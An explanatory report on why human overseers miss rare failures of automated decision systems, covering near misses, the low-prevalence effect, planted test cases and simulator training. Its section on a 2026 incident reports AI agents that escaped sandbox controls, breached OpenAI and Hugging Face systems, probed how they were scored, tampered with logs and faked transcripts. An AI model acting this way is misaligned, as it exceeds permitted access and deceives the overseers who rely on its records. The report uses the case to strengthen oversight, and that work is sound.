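In the month described above, nine of the ten approved misreadings affected families who could pay their rent. The tenth family appealed in time. Its case was a near miss, an event that could have become a serious failure but was stopped or happened to do no harm. An office with few serious failures may have many near misses.

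People can mistake a near miss for proof that everything is safe. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager with the near miss about as well as the successful one, and rated both differently from the one who had failed. In further experiments, people who had information about near misses made riskier choices than people who didn't.

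This isn't necessarily irrational, since a harmless ending is some evidence of safety. But it is usually weak evidence. Suppose the office doesn't know whether a wrongful refusal leads to an eviction one time in ten or one time in 100, and considers both equally likely. One refusal then ends without an eviction. The chance of that was 90% on the first assumption and 99% on the second, so the probability of the more dangerous rate should fall from 50% to

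0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.99) ≈ 48%.

After ten harmless refusals it should fall to 28%, so a long series is informative. An overseer who relaxes after one or two is giving too much weight to luck. Dillon and Tinsley considered whether their participants were updating probabilities in this way, and concluded that a near miss made the risk feel smaller without necessarily lowering people's estimate of its probability. If so, reminding overseers of the statistics may not help much, because overseers may already accept them.

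How a trainer describes a near miss may help more. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, an article for workplace safety professionals, says that people are much more likely to find near misses reassuring than alarming. But the title of a follow-up by Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, indicates that the effect can go in either direction. People tend to relax when an account stresses that nothing happened, and to take more precautions when it stresses how nearly somebody came to harm. The entry "refusal corrected two days before the eviction date" will probably make overseers more careful than "refusal corrected on appeal", which presents the same case as evidence that the system works.

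A near miss is good evidence about serious failures if it had the same causes and only luck prevented the harm. The case of the family that appealed two days before its eviction meets this test. A case is harder to interpret if a safeguard stopped the failure. Suppose a second reviewer catches nine out of ten wrongful refusals in cases with rent arrears. Each catch shows that the safeguard works, but also that the office depends on it. If the number of catches doubles, the number of failures that slip through will probably double too.

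Many everyday errors have different causes from serious failures, so the office can't learn about serious failures by studying them. Of the 100 wrong decisions in a month, 60 might be underpayments of a few euros caused by a rounding fault. If the office fixed the fault, a manager could truthfully report 60% fewer wrong decisions, but just as many families would lose their homes. Overseers who had practised on rounding errors would also be no better at noticing a misread pay period. A trainer should trace the known serious failures back to their first steps before using everyday errors as substitutes. If nine of last year's twelve serious failures began with a misread document, small errors that began the same way are useful practice material. If most began in ways that never appear among the small errors, the trainer needs other material.

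### One event with a long record

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of several AI models when agents running on them got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. The agents compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model running with reduced safeguards. Few failures of AI agents have such a detailed public record.

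OpenAI's report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face is 37 pages long, and an outside analysis published the same day is 91 (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, carried out the analysis. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They worked from transcripts of the agents' actions and from messages the agents had exchanged on an unauthorised message board. OpenAI also asked advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its understanding of what had happened in its own network and at Hugging Face.

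A reviewer can use such records to reconstruct how the event developed and when somebody could have stopped it. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months before the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. These earlier escapes were near misses, and OpenAI's staff may have found them reassuring, as Dillon and Tinsley would predict. They may also have had too many alerts to read. To find out, a reviewer would need to know how many similar alerts in the same weeks were not followed by an incident, because warning signs are easier to recognise afterwards.

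The messages also give some idea of the agents' goal. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the investigators concluded that the goal was to understand how the program that scored the agents' test worked. An overseer who knows this can watch for agents that try to find out how they are scored, which is more useful than a general warning that agents can misbehave.

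However, the agents had also interfered with the evidence. Greenblatt (2026) says in a summary of the investigation that they tried to tamper with logs, and noze reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined had been faked. A benefits program may leave gaps in a record, but it doesn't try to deceive its readers. Organisations that oversee agents should therefore keep at least one copy of the log that the agents can't write to, and reviewers should compare an agent's account of its actions with records from other systems.

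Nobody can estimate a failure rate from this record. According to noze, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 of the agents took part in the attack. That 58% is not an estimate of how often such agents take part in attacks, because they were reading each other's messages and their choices were not independent. Under the rule of three, the whole incident is closer to one case than to 1,200.

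The causes are also only partly clear. METR wants investigators to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned measures would remove the cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A full investigation of this kind could take weeks or months. The August investigation was much narrower. Fortune says that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, although Redwood Research's edition of the report (2026) gives the scope as 26 June to 13 July. Both periods begin well after the behaviour first appeared in May.

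OpenAI (2026) states in its technical report that the guardrails it uses in its products would have detected the incident as unsafe. This is useful, but the test covers only one incident, whose details were already known. It doesn't show how often the guardrails would stop harmless work, or whether anybody would have responded to the alarm.

A trainer could still make a good exercise from the incident. She might show overseers what the staff could see when the first escape was discovered, withhold the outcome, and ask whether they would stop the test, report the escape or carry on. She can leave out the technical details of the attack, since an overseer only needs to recognise that an agent has left its permitted area and know whom to call. One of the investigators calls the incident a major warning shot, and possibly the last one, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. If that is right,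 trainers would be unwise to wait for a larger sample.

### Records of a model that no longer runs

The model behind most of the incident will eventually be replaced, and nobody knows how much of the agents' behaviour, or of the everyday errors, will carry over to its successor. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) show in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* that an update can make an AI system more accurate and still make people who work with it perform worse, because they have learned when to trust the old version. The researchers measure an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right.

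Suppose a new version of the benefits software makes 60 errors in 10,000 decisions, where the old one made 100. Of the old errors, 80 are gone and 20 remain, but the new version also makes 40 errors in cases the old one got right. Overseers catch 60% of the errors they know and 10% of the unfamiliar ones.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar errors | 100 | 20 |
| Unfamiliar errors | 0 | 40 |
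| Errors that overseers miss | 40 | 8 + 36 = 44 |

The software makes 40% fewer errors, yet slightly more errors reach claimants. This is hard to detect from the compatibility score. The new version is right in 9,860 of the 9,900 cases that the old one got right, so its score is 99.6%, even though two thirds of its errors are new to the overseers. When errors are rare, an office learns more from the number of new errors than from the score.

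In tests on three high-stakes tasks, Bansal and colleagues found that ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates. They suggest that developers penalise new errors when retraining a system, though this can reduce accuracy. Lessons about language models can also go out of date, since Stringham and colleagues found fewer error patterns worth teaching in the stronger of two models. A trainer who kept using the weaker model's list would mostly teach people to distrust correct answers.

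An office that has stored its inputs can look for the new version's errors without waiting for them to occur in use. It can run both versions on last month's 10,000 claims and review only those on which they disagree. If each output is either "grant" or "refuse", one version must be wrong in every disagreement. The office would therefore check 120 files, made up of 80 that only the old version got wrong and all 40 new errors. Two random samples of 120 files would together contain about one new error on average. The comparison misses the 20 errors that both versions make, but the trainer's collection should already contain cases like these. With a year of inputs, the office could also look for new serious failures among about 1,440 disagreements, before any of them harms a claimant.

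This works less well for coding agents. An agent's next step depends on the files it has just changed and the replies it has received, so a new model's actions soon diverge from the old one's, and there is then no stored situation in which to compare them. The trainer may have to rebuild much of her collection after each major update. Cases in which a person made the mistake, such as seeing an alert and not passing it on, are the most likely to stay useful.

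## Why are rare failures missed, and do planted or simulated failures help?

An overseer can know what a misread payslip looks like and still overlook the next one because she has seen few lately. People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for a tool in pictures made of overlapping, half-transparent photographs. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did. They rarely reported a tool that wasn't there.

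Whether people spot a target seems to depend on how often that particular kind of target appears, not on how often they find anything at all. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches. These came from a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rare items may also have been harder to see, but the comparison is still worrying for the invented benefits office, where one output in 100 is wrong but only one in 10,000 is a serious failure.

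### Stopping early, wanting more evidence, looking in the wrong place

Researchers have three main explanations. People may stop searching too early because they have learned from many empty pictures that a quick look is usually enough. In the experiment with the tools, they answered "no tool" much faster when tools were rare. They may also want more evidence before they report something they have seen. Finally, their attention may be less well guided when tools are rare, because they haven't just seen several tools that would lead them to look at tool-like shapes first.

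In the office, an overseer who approves a refusal without opening the payslip has stopped early. If she opens it, finds the dates a little odd and still lets the refusal stand, her criterion for overturning a refusal is strict. If she reads the address and the employer's name but never looks at the dates, her attention was poorly guided.

Eye trackers help to tell these apart. Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues (2019), in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, distinguish failures of guidance, in which the searcher looks at the target late or never, from failures of decision, in which she looks at it but doesn't recognise it. Researchers still disagree about how much each contributes. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* argues that early stopping doesn't explain the misses in searches where the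 display keeps changing. Some misses in the laboratory may also be slips, in which people who have pressed "no" a hundred times press it again out of habit. In one experiment, people who could correct their last answer caught such mistakes.

A stricter criterion is partly sensible. When errors are rare, most files that look suspicious are fine. In signal detection theory, the overseer should intervene once a file looks so suspicious that this degree of suspicion is at least β times as likely with a wrong output as with a correct one, where

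β = (1 − *p*) ÷ *p* × (cost of a needless look ÷ net gain from a justified look).

For everyday errors in the office, *p* is 1%, a needless look costs €20 and a justified one gains €380, so β is about 5.2. For serious failures, *p* is 0.01% and the gain is €39,980, so β is about 5.0. Serious failures are rarer, but their greater harm makes up for this, so the overseer should be about equally ready to act on signs of either.

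But if she sets her criterion by how rare serious failures are and ignores how much harm they do, treating each one as though it too were worth €380, β rises to 526. With a d′ of 2.2, she would then catch 4% of serious failures, compared with 64% at the right criterion, even though her eyesight and knowledge of payslips are unchanged.

### Cancers in the normal workload

Experts doing their real job miss rare targets too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 of which showed cancer, into the ordinary work of a hospital's breast-screening service over nine months. This raised the share of cancers from about 0.3% to about 1%, and none of the 14 radiologists reported noticing the extra cases. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in one sitting, knowing it was a study.

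| | In the clinic, about 1% cancers | In the laboratory, 50% cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases reported as abnormal | 20% | 27% |

All six radiologists found the same seven of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed, and at least one of them found each of the other eight, so the cancers were visible. The two settings differed in more than the share of cancers, because staff in a real clinic would notice if that share were raised to 50%. But radiologists would probably try harder for apparently real patients than for an experiment, so lack of effort is an unlikely explanation for the misses.

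These figures give a d′ of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, so a stricter criterion may not fully explain the difference between the two settings. With only 50 cancers, though, the gap in d′ could be due to chance.

### When the software is nearly always right

As software improves, its errors become rarer and therefore harder to catch. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* reports that people struggled to notice a machine-learning model's rare errors. Even in an experiment where the model was right only half the time, the participants who noticed fewer errors overestimated how good it was.

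A slow decline is also hard to notice. In *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, an aid became less reliable without people being told. When the drop was small, people were less likely to report a failure if the aid had started at 90% reliability. An overseer whose software has worked well for a year may be slow to notice that an update has made it worse.

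A second problem is that people working with AI often do worse than the AI would alone, according to In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, which attributes this to how people deal with highly reliable systems, not to faults in the AI. Arithmetic explains part of it. Team A overrides 60% of wrong outputs and 2.4% of correct ones, so, as calculated earlier, it adds more errors than it removes if nobody takes a closer look first. The table compares that result with how the same team would do with less accurate software.

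| Per 10,000 decisions | Software wrong 10% of the time | Software wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the software | 1,000 | 100 |
| Errors the team removes | 600 | 60 |
| Errors the team adds | 220 | 240 |
| Errors left | 620 | 280 |

The team prevents 380 errors with the poor software but, with the same skill, adds 180 errors with the good software. The break-even point is an error rate of about 4%. The team could respond by overriding less, but then it would miss more of the errors that remain. In practice, people seem to adjust too little. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) reports an experiment in which 127 people used diagnostic aids less efficiently as the aids became more useful.

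So overseers can trust a reliable system both too much and too little, overriding some of its many correct outputs and letting its few wrong ones through. Ohio State's *How AI support can go wrong in safety critical settings* describes a study of AI predictions about patients' risk of a medical emergency. Accurate predictions improved people's performance by 50% to 60%, but performance collapsed when the predictions were most wrong.

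One remedy is for overseers to examine a doubtful case more closely instead of overriding the software immediately. Another, suggested earlier, is for them to judge the case before seeing the software's decision. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* cites preliminary evidence that judging first reduces over-reliance. It also found that performance fell steeply when an AI gave wrong advice on matching faces. The office could also let the software decide alone on types of claim where overseers have never improved the results, and spend the time saved on the others.

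Simply telling people how accurate the system is may make their decisions worse. In *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search*, Kunar, Montana and Watson (2024) found this effect in simulated mammography tasks.

### Fictional threats at the airport

If people miss failures because failures are rare, an organisation can try making them less rare. Airports have done this for years. A baggage screener may never see a real bomb in her whole career, so the X-ray machine shows her invented ones. The method is called threat image projection, and it works like this:

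1. The system takes the X-ray image of a passenger's bag and merges a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into it.
2. The screener, who doesn't know which bags have been altered, clears or rejects the bag as usual.
3. If she spots the threat, the system tells her immediately that it was fictional.
4. The system logs whether she found it and calculates her hit rate.
5. At many airports, under EU rules, a screener who falls below a minimum hit rate has to retrain and pass a test before she may go back to screening.

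The system therefore makes threats more frequent, gives feedback that the real work almost never provides, and measures performance.

All three depend on the images looking real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners at a European airport rated 600 altered images from their own machines and judged 34% unrealistic in some way. In some, the threat lay at an odd angle or seemed to pass through another object. Others looked technically fine but showed something no terrorist would do, such as putting a gun on top of a small purse. The screeners judged 8% of the images of packed bags unrealistic, compared with 65% of the images of loose items in a tray.

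Screeners at this airport found 88% of the fictional threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues think such scores probably overstate how many real threats screeners would find, since clumsy fakes should be easier to spot. They still consider the scores useful for comparing screeners, because people who do well on fictional threats also do well in certification tests. Their view seems right, so an office shouldn't treat an 88% hit rate on planted cases as proof that only 12% of real errors get through. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% among baggage screeners. The two figures aren't directly comparable, but they differ so much that it's hard to be confident in either.

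*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) mentions research in which detection rates rose at airports that had adopted the method compared with airports that hadn't, and in which screeners found the work more engaging. These findings don't settle whether the method makes screeners better at finding real threats, because airports that adopt a new system may differ in other ways and American data on screeners' performance are secret. Laboratory experiments offer a cleaner test.

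### Four experiments with planted targets

Earlier attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect had mostly failed. People still missed rare targets when researchers made them wait before answering, filmed them, or showed them which parts of a picture they hadn't looked at yet. One exception was a short burst of trials in which half the pictures contained a target and people learned the answer each time. Becker and colleagues wanted to know whether the same trials would help if scattered through the work, as they are at airports.

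In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the 250 ordinary trials contained a T, and students got no feedback on them. Each student did one block like this and another with 50 extra trials. Some students got the extra trials in a burst in the middle, where half contained a T, and others got them scattered throughout the block, where all contained a T. After each extra trial, the screen showed where the T had been or said that there hadn't been one. Students found a larger share of the ordinary Ts with either version, and the scattered trials worked as well as the burst. Students also took slightly longer to answer "no T", about 3.0 seconds instead of 2.8, which suggests that they searched more thoroughly.

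The second experiment tested whether the benefit spreads to other targets. Among Ls and Qs, 160 students looked for either a T or an O, each present in 10% of the ordinary trials. The 50 planted targets were all the same letter for some students, split 80 to 20 for others, and split evenly for the rest. Performance improved most for the letter that made up all the planted targets, by 0.82 standard deviations, and improved by 0.25 for a letter that made up a fifth of them. It did not improve for the letter that never appeared among the planted targets, although students knew to look for it and had practised finding it.

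For the third experiment, Becker and colleagues tracked the eyes of 32 students, with 24 letters on the screen instead of 12 and an 80 to 20 split. Students with planted targets inspected about as many letters before giving up as those without (16.8 on average, against 16.5), but they inspected different ones. If most of the planted targets were Os, they looked at Qs first for about the first 12 glances. The share of targets they never looked at fell from 17.8% to 12.5%, while the share they looked at without recognising hardly changed. In this experiment, planting mainly helped to guide attention and didn't noticeably loosen the criterion or lengthen the search.

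The last experiment tested whether the feedback was necessary. Of the 81 students, 43 were told the answer after each planted trial. For the other 38, the planted trials looked the same as the rest.

| Ordinary targets found | Without planted targets | With planted targets |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 3, both letters | 68.0% | 75.6% |
| Experiment 4, both letters | 68.7% | 74.4% |
| Experiment 4, letter planted often | 70.5% | 78.9% |
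| Experiment 4, letter planted seldom | 66.9% | 69.9% |

The gain from planting did not differ significantly between students with and without feedback. Becker and colleagues conclude that planting helps mainly by making the target seem more common. This fits the other three experiments, but it is an inference, and a comparison of 43 people with 38 could easily miss a moderate effect of feedback. There is a hint of such an effect in the results for the letter that seldom appeared in planted trials, where students improved slightly with feedback and not at all without it. Students without feedback also missed about 30% of the planted targets, and targets they didn't notice can't have made targets seem more common. Becker and colleagues still recommend feedback, which takes little effort to provide.

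A bigger obstacle to copying this is the number of planted errors required. In the first experiment, the planted Ts raised the share of trials with a target from 10% to 25%. An overseer in the benefits office who reviews 500 outputs a month, five of them wrong, would need about 160 planted errors to reach 25%. The mammography study planted far fewer cases, and the radiologists still missed 30% of the cancers, though the study wasn't designed to test whether planting helps. Planting errors so rarely that overseers don't notice the planting may be good for measuring their performance but not enough to improve it.

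A few planted errors a month are enough to measure an overseer's hit rate. At ten a month, the office would have 120 per overseer after a year. If an overseer's true hit rate on them were 60%, the estimate would usually fall between 51% and 69%, which is about as precise as the estimate for a whole team from 6,000 second reviews. However, it would cover only the kinds of error that somebody had thought of planting.

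### Failures nobody has planted yet

The most important result for a trainer is that performance did not improve on the letter that was never planted. Most offices would take their planted cases from the record, because that is where they have known answers. If every planted file contains a misread payslip, overseers will probably learn to look at the pay period first, but they may be no quicker to notice that the software has started sending mail to old addresses. Becker and colleagues found no significant loss for the unplanted letter, so the narrow focus may do no harm, but it can leave overseers as unprepared for a new kind of failure as before.

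It is unclear how closely planted failures must resemble real ones to help. Ts and Os were chosen to have nothing in common, and real failures usually overlap more. In the earlier experiment, bursts helped people searching for guns and knives, even though the weapons in the bursts differed from those in the ordinary trials. A varied set of weapons may make people look for weapons in general. Becker and colleagues consider this an open question.

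Another approach is to teach people what harmless things look like, so that anything unfamiliar stands out. In *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training* (2021), Muhl-Richardson, Parker and colleagues taught three groups of 20 novices to name objects in X-ray images. One group saw only threats, one saw only safe items, and one saw a mixture. Everyone then judged 168 bags, half of which contained a threat they had not seen before.

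| Training | Threats found | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats only | 74% | 38% | 1.00 |
| Safe items only | 62% | 15% | 1.46 |
| Both | 70% | 19% | 1.45 |

People who trained only on safe items were better at telling safe bags from dangerous ones (a higher d′) than people who trained on threats, but they found fewer threats because they tended to call bags safe. Mixed training looks like the best compromise, because it gave the same d′ as training on safe items and a hit rate not significantly below that of the threat-trained group. The test supports only limited conclusions for trainers, because half of the bags were dangerous and the individual threats, although new, belonged to types that the threat-trained group had studied. New types of threat might have widened the gap between the groups, but nobody tested that.

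This is a reason for the benefits office to include many correct files in a course and ask trainees to explain why each is correct. An overseer who knows how an ordinary letter to a claimant is produced has some chance of noticing a strange one, even if the fault is new.

### Flight simulators

Airlines can't plant an engine fire on a passenger flight, so pilots practise such events in simulators. Traditional refresher training repeated a fixed list of manoeuvres, such as handling an engine failure on take-off, based largely on accidents with early jets. In 2013 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, published a manual for evidence-based training, an alternative that uses records from actual flying to help choose what pilots practise.

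An airline combines several kinds of record. Flight data recorders show what its aircraft did on thousands of ordinary flights. Incident reports add what the crew saw and intended, which the recorders can't supply. Earlier simulator results show which skills are weak. In an invented example, flight data show that aircraft often approach one airport too fast, and crews report that controllers there change the runway at the last minute. Simulator results show that many crews respond by reprogramming the flight computer when they should break off the landing. The trainer then writes a scenario with a late runway change and a tailwind, perhaps at a different airport so that crews can't recognise it from a colleague's description.

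The instructor grades the landing and also general skills such as communication, managing the workload and keeping track of the situation, since crews will need these skills in emergencies that no scenario contains. A session typically starts with an assessment flight, after which the crew practises particular manoeuvres and then flies longer scenarios. The topics rotate over about three years, and the grades go back into the airline's records.

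It is very hard to show whether all this prevents accidents. Accidents are so rare that an airline could go many years without one under the old training or the new, and by the rule of three, a clean record would be little evidence about either. Simulator experiments can answer narrower questions. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, gave 18 airline pilots three emergencies from their regular training. The pilots responded well and much alike when an emergency came in the familiar way, but their responses were worse and varied widely when the same emergency came unexpectedly. They had little practice in recognising when to use the responses they had learned.

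Unpredictable practice seems to help people handle new failures. In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*, Landman, van Oorschot and colleagues (2018) had one group of pilots practise control problems in varied, unpredictable scenarios and another group practise them in a fixed, predictable way. The first group did better in a surprise test that required them to adapt what they had learned to a new situation. This is some of the best support for the idea that training can prepare people for failures they haven't met, although the simulator study was small and the new problem was related to the ones they had practised.

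The office could build something similar from the chain of events that led to an eviction. A trainee would get the refusal, then a confused phone call from the claimant, then a note about rent arrears, and would have to decide at each point whether to reopen the case and whom to call. For a coding agent, a trainer can copy a project into an isolated environment and script the agent to start deleting things it shouldn't. Such exercises can simulate harm on a scale that nobody would risk in live work.

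Simulators don't remove the low-prevalence effect, because people in a simulator expect something to go wrong, whereas an overseer reviewing her 400th file of the month doesn't. Simulators are better for practising what to do after noticing a failure, and planted cases are better for practising noticing one.

### From pictures to case files

Almost all of this evidence comes from people looking at pictures, while overseers of benefits software and coding agents mostly read. The effect also occurs outside static pictures of objects. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which people became more reluctant to report rare road hazards in videos, rare abnormal blood cells and rare mismatches between two faces.

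In these experiments, however, the effect appeared only when people got feedback on their answers. Without it, they didn't know how rare the targets were. In some related tasks, where people sorted single images into categories, the effect reversed without feedback, and people counted more borderline cases as belonging to a category as it became rarer. Overseers in the benefits office seldom learn whether they were right, so rarity may affect them less than it affects people in a laboratory, or differently.

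Feedback on planted errors leads an overseer to expect errors often. If she gets feedback on all her decisions instead, she learns that 99 times out of 100 there was nothing to find. The realistic practice set recommended earlier, which shows trainees the consequences of their needless interventions, could therefore make them too reluctant to intervene. A trainer who uses one should show separately how much harm a single missed failure can do.

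The three mechanisms probably don't transfer equally well. Stopping early should transfer, because a reader can skip the attachments just as a searcher can skip a corner of the picture. A strict criterion should too, since it affects what people decide rather than what they see. Guidance is more doubtful. A searcher can see a T at a glance, but an overseer has to read the dates and do a sum to notice that "the dates cover four weeks, so the monthly income is wrong". Planted payslip faults might usefully teach overseers to check the dates, but this habit may behave differently from the way a familiar shape draws attention.

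There seems to be no published experiment in which an organisation planted wrong outputs among case files or agent logs and then measured whether its overseers caught more real errors. Anthropic's test with dangerous commands used a similar method, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the test measured oversight without trying to improve it.

The office could run such a test itself. For three months, it would plant payslip faults in the files of ten overseers and address faults in the files of the other ten. In the fourth month, it would give everyone ten planted files of each kind, which makes 200 files with a familiar kind of fault and 200 with an unfamiliar one. If overseers caught 70% of the first and 55% of the second, the gap would be about three times its standard error (somewhat less if overseers differ a lot in how they respond). This would mean that the lesson from the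 letters holds for case files. If the hit rates were equal, planting could have helped with both kinds of fault or with neither, so the office should also give everyone a few planted files before the test starts, as a baseline.

### What planting costs

Planted errors can make people intervene more often even when nothing is wrong. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that the bursts of frequent targets in the earlier experiment increased false alarms as well as hits. Becker and colleagues saw no such increase, but their task was to tell Ts from Ls, which people rarely confuse. Real files are more ambiguous, so planted errors may still increase false alarms there.

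Suppose the office plants ten errors per overseer each month, 200 in all. Team A's hit rate rises from 60% to 70%, and its false alarms from 240 to 400. The ten extra errors it catches are worth €3,800 after the cost of looking, and the 160 extra false alarms cost €3,200. The remaining €600 covers the planting only if each planted file costs less than €3 to write and review, which is unlikely. If the planted cases resemble the one serious failure that occurs each month, and raise the chance of catching that €40,000 failure by 10 points, they are worth another €4,000. The office should therefore plant cases that resemble serious failures rather than small underpayments.

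Planted errors can make overseers less likely to believe that an error is real. If an overseer sees five real errors a month and ten planted ones, two thirds of them are fake, and she may start to treat a real one as another test. At airports, nearly every gun screeners see on the screen is fake. Systems usually guard against this by revealing a planted case only after the screener has responded, so she has to treat each one as real until then. Overseers may also learn to recognize planted cases by signs that have nothing to do with the error. For example, a clerk who makes planted files by editing old claims could leave the same reference number or typeface in all of them. Riz à Porta and colleagues suggest combining the threat and bag images in advance so that somebody can check the result, and a claims office can also prepare its planted files early enough for someone to check them.

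Planting may work because it makes overseers believe errors are more common than they are. If so, an overseer who learns the true rate might relax again. The false belief may also make her think worse of the software than it deserves. The office should tell its staff that it plants cases, and it shouldn't lie about how many. The experiments with letters don't show whether planting still works on people who know the true rate.

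Finally, a decision on a planted case could take effect by mistake. Approving a planted refusal must not send out a letter, and approving a planted grant must not trigger a payment. In the mammography study, Evans and colleagues gave each planted case a fictitious name, date of birth and number, and blocked it from any official reading. Radiologists learned that a case was planted only when they tried to file a final report of an abnormality. Evans and colleagues found this laborious to arrange by hand, but an office that plants cases every month could automate it.

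The benefits office would need to invent claimants, because altering a real person's claim could harm that person if the block fails. Each planted case would also need a hidden mark, which the payment and letter systems would check before acting. The mark has to stay in the decision record permanently. Otherwise somebody could later count 2,400 planted errors a year as the software's own, or developers could retrain the software on the invented claims.

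## How do blame, targets and staff monitoring change the record?

A year of second reviews and planted cases would give the benefits office a hit rate for each of its twenty overseers, and their managers will probably want to see it. Overseers who know this have a reason to protect themselves. They may then fill in every field of the log but record what was safe to do instead of what they thought was right, which is what a trainer needs to know.

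### Punishing overrides

An overseer who overrides the software is alone responsible for the result. If she approves a wrong output, the software was wrong too, and often nobody finds out. The EDPS notes that people may leave an output alone for fear of the consequences if the system later proves right. Suppose an overseer thinks a refusal has a 30% chance of being wrong, six times the 5% at which a closer look becomes worthwhile. If her manager criticises every unnecessary intervention, she can expect criticism seven times out of ten when she intervenes, so approving the refusal is safer for her.

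Something like this happened in the Polish job centres mentioned earlier, where advisers could change the category of support an algorithm had chosen. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite ministry figures in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* showing that advisers changed only 0.58% of categories. Many knew how, since 49.3% had done it at least once. But they had to type a justification, the ministry could see each change, and the software warned them that it registered all changes. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that staff mostly lacked time to consider decisions in detail, but also feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

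We can't tell from the 0.58% how much of this was fear. In December 2014 the average interview took 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per question, so haste could explain a lot of it, and some advisers may simply have agreed with the algorithm. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) provides better evidence, drawn from interviews and documents as well as statistics. It found that staff were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to override it, and that they worked around it without openly correcting it. *How Context Matters*, another study of the same system, identifies four kinds of influence on this oversight: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology.

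Advisers had many ways to work around the questionnaire. They entered the answers to 16 of its 24 questions, choosing from lists that the unemployed person couldn't see. The question about what made it difficult to take up work had 22 possible answers, but homelessness was not one of them. One adviser chose "too much competition" for homeless people if she thought the real problem was that they had no address. Advisers also said they made sure that, whatever the automatic score, a homeless person ended up in the third category, which offered hardly any support.

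So the log might describe a homeless man as someone facing too much competition for jobs, and show that the algorithm put him in the third category and nobody overrode it. A trainee would learn that the algorithm handles such people correctly, and that competition for jobs is a good reason to deny someone support. A second reviewer would probably agree with the decision, because she would see the same false input. Appeals wouldn't correct the record either, because unemployed people couldn't appeal against their category.

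The benefits office can look for suppressed disagreement by comparing the judgements that overseers record before seeing an output with what they do afterwards. If an overseer often writes "grant" and then approves a refusal without opening any documents, she either trusts the software too much or is afraid to contradict it. Training might help with excessive trust, but not with fear. The comparison works only if managers can't see the earlier judgement. Otherwise a frightened overseer will learn to write down the decision she expects from the software.

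### Rewarding volume

From 2016 to 2019, Australia used a system known as Robodebt to recover overpaid benefits. It compared the income people had reported to Centrelink, the social security agency, with their tax records. According to the EDPS, employees were formally responsible for checking the debt notices, but many processed them without proper review. Internal policies and performance targets that prioritized the number of notices over their accuracy contributed to this.

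The comparison was also flawed. Tax records showed a year's income, which the system often spread evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while on benefits. The average made it look as though she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, so she appeared to owe money. In 2019 the government conceded in court that such an average did not prove a debt.

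Each entry in a log of these decisions would show two mismatched income figures, a debt notice and a quick approval. A trainee who studied a thousand of them would come to believe that a mismatch proves a debt and that a minute is long enough to check. Most of the entries would also come from fast workers. If one employee takes a minute per file and another takes ten, a random sample of their work will contain about ten decisions by the first for every one by the second.

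Targets were only part of the problem. Superiors set the method, and an employee who followed it carefully would have reached the same wrong result. More time for each file would have helped only if staff had also been free to reject the average.

Rewards can also distort outcomes. Polish job centres with better results received extra money, which they could pay to staff as bonuses. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report that staff therefore gave places on employment programmes to the more promising candidates. The records would show many participants finding work, and a trainee might conclude that staff had chosen the people the programmes helped most, when some of them would probably have found a job anyway.

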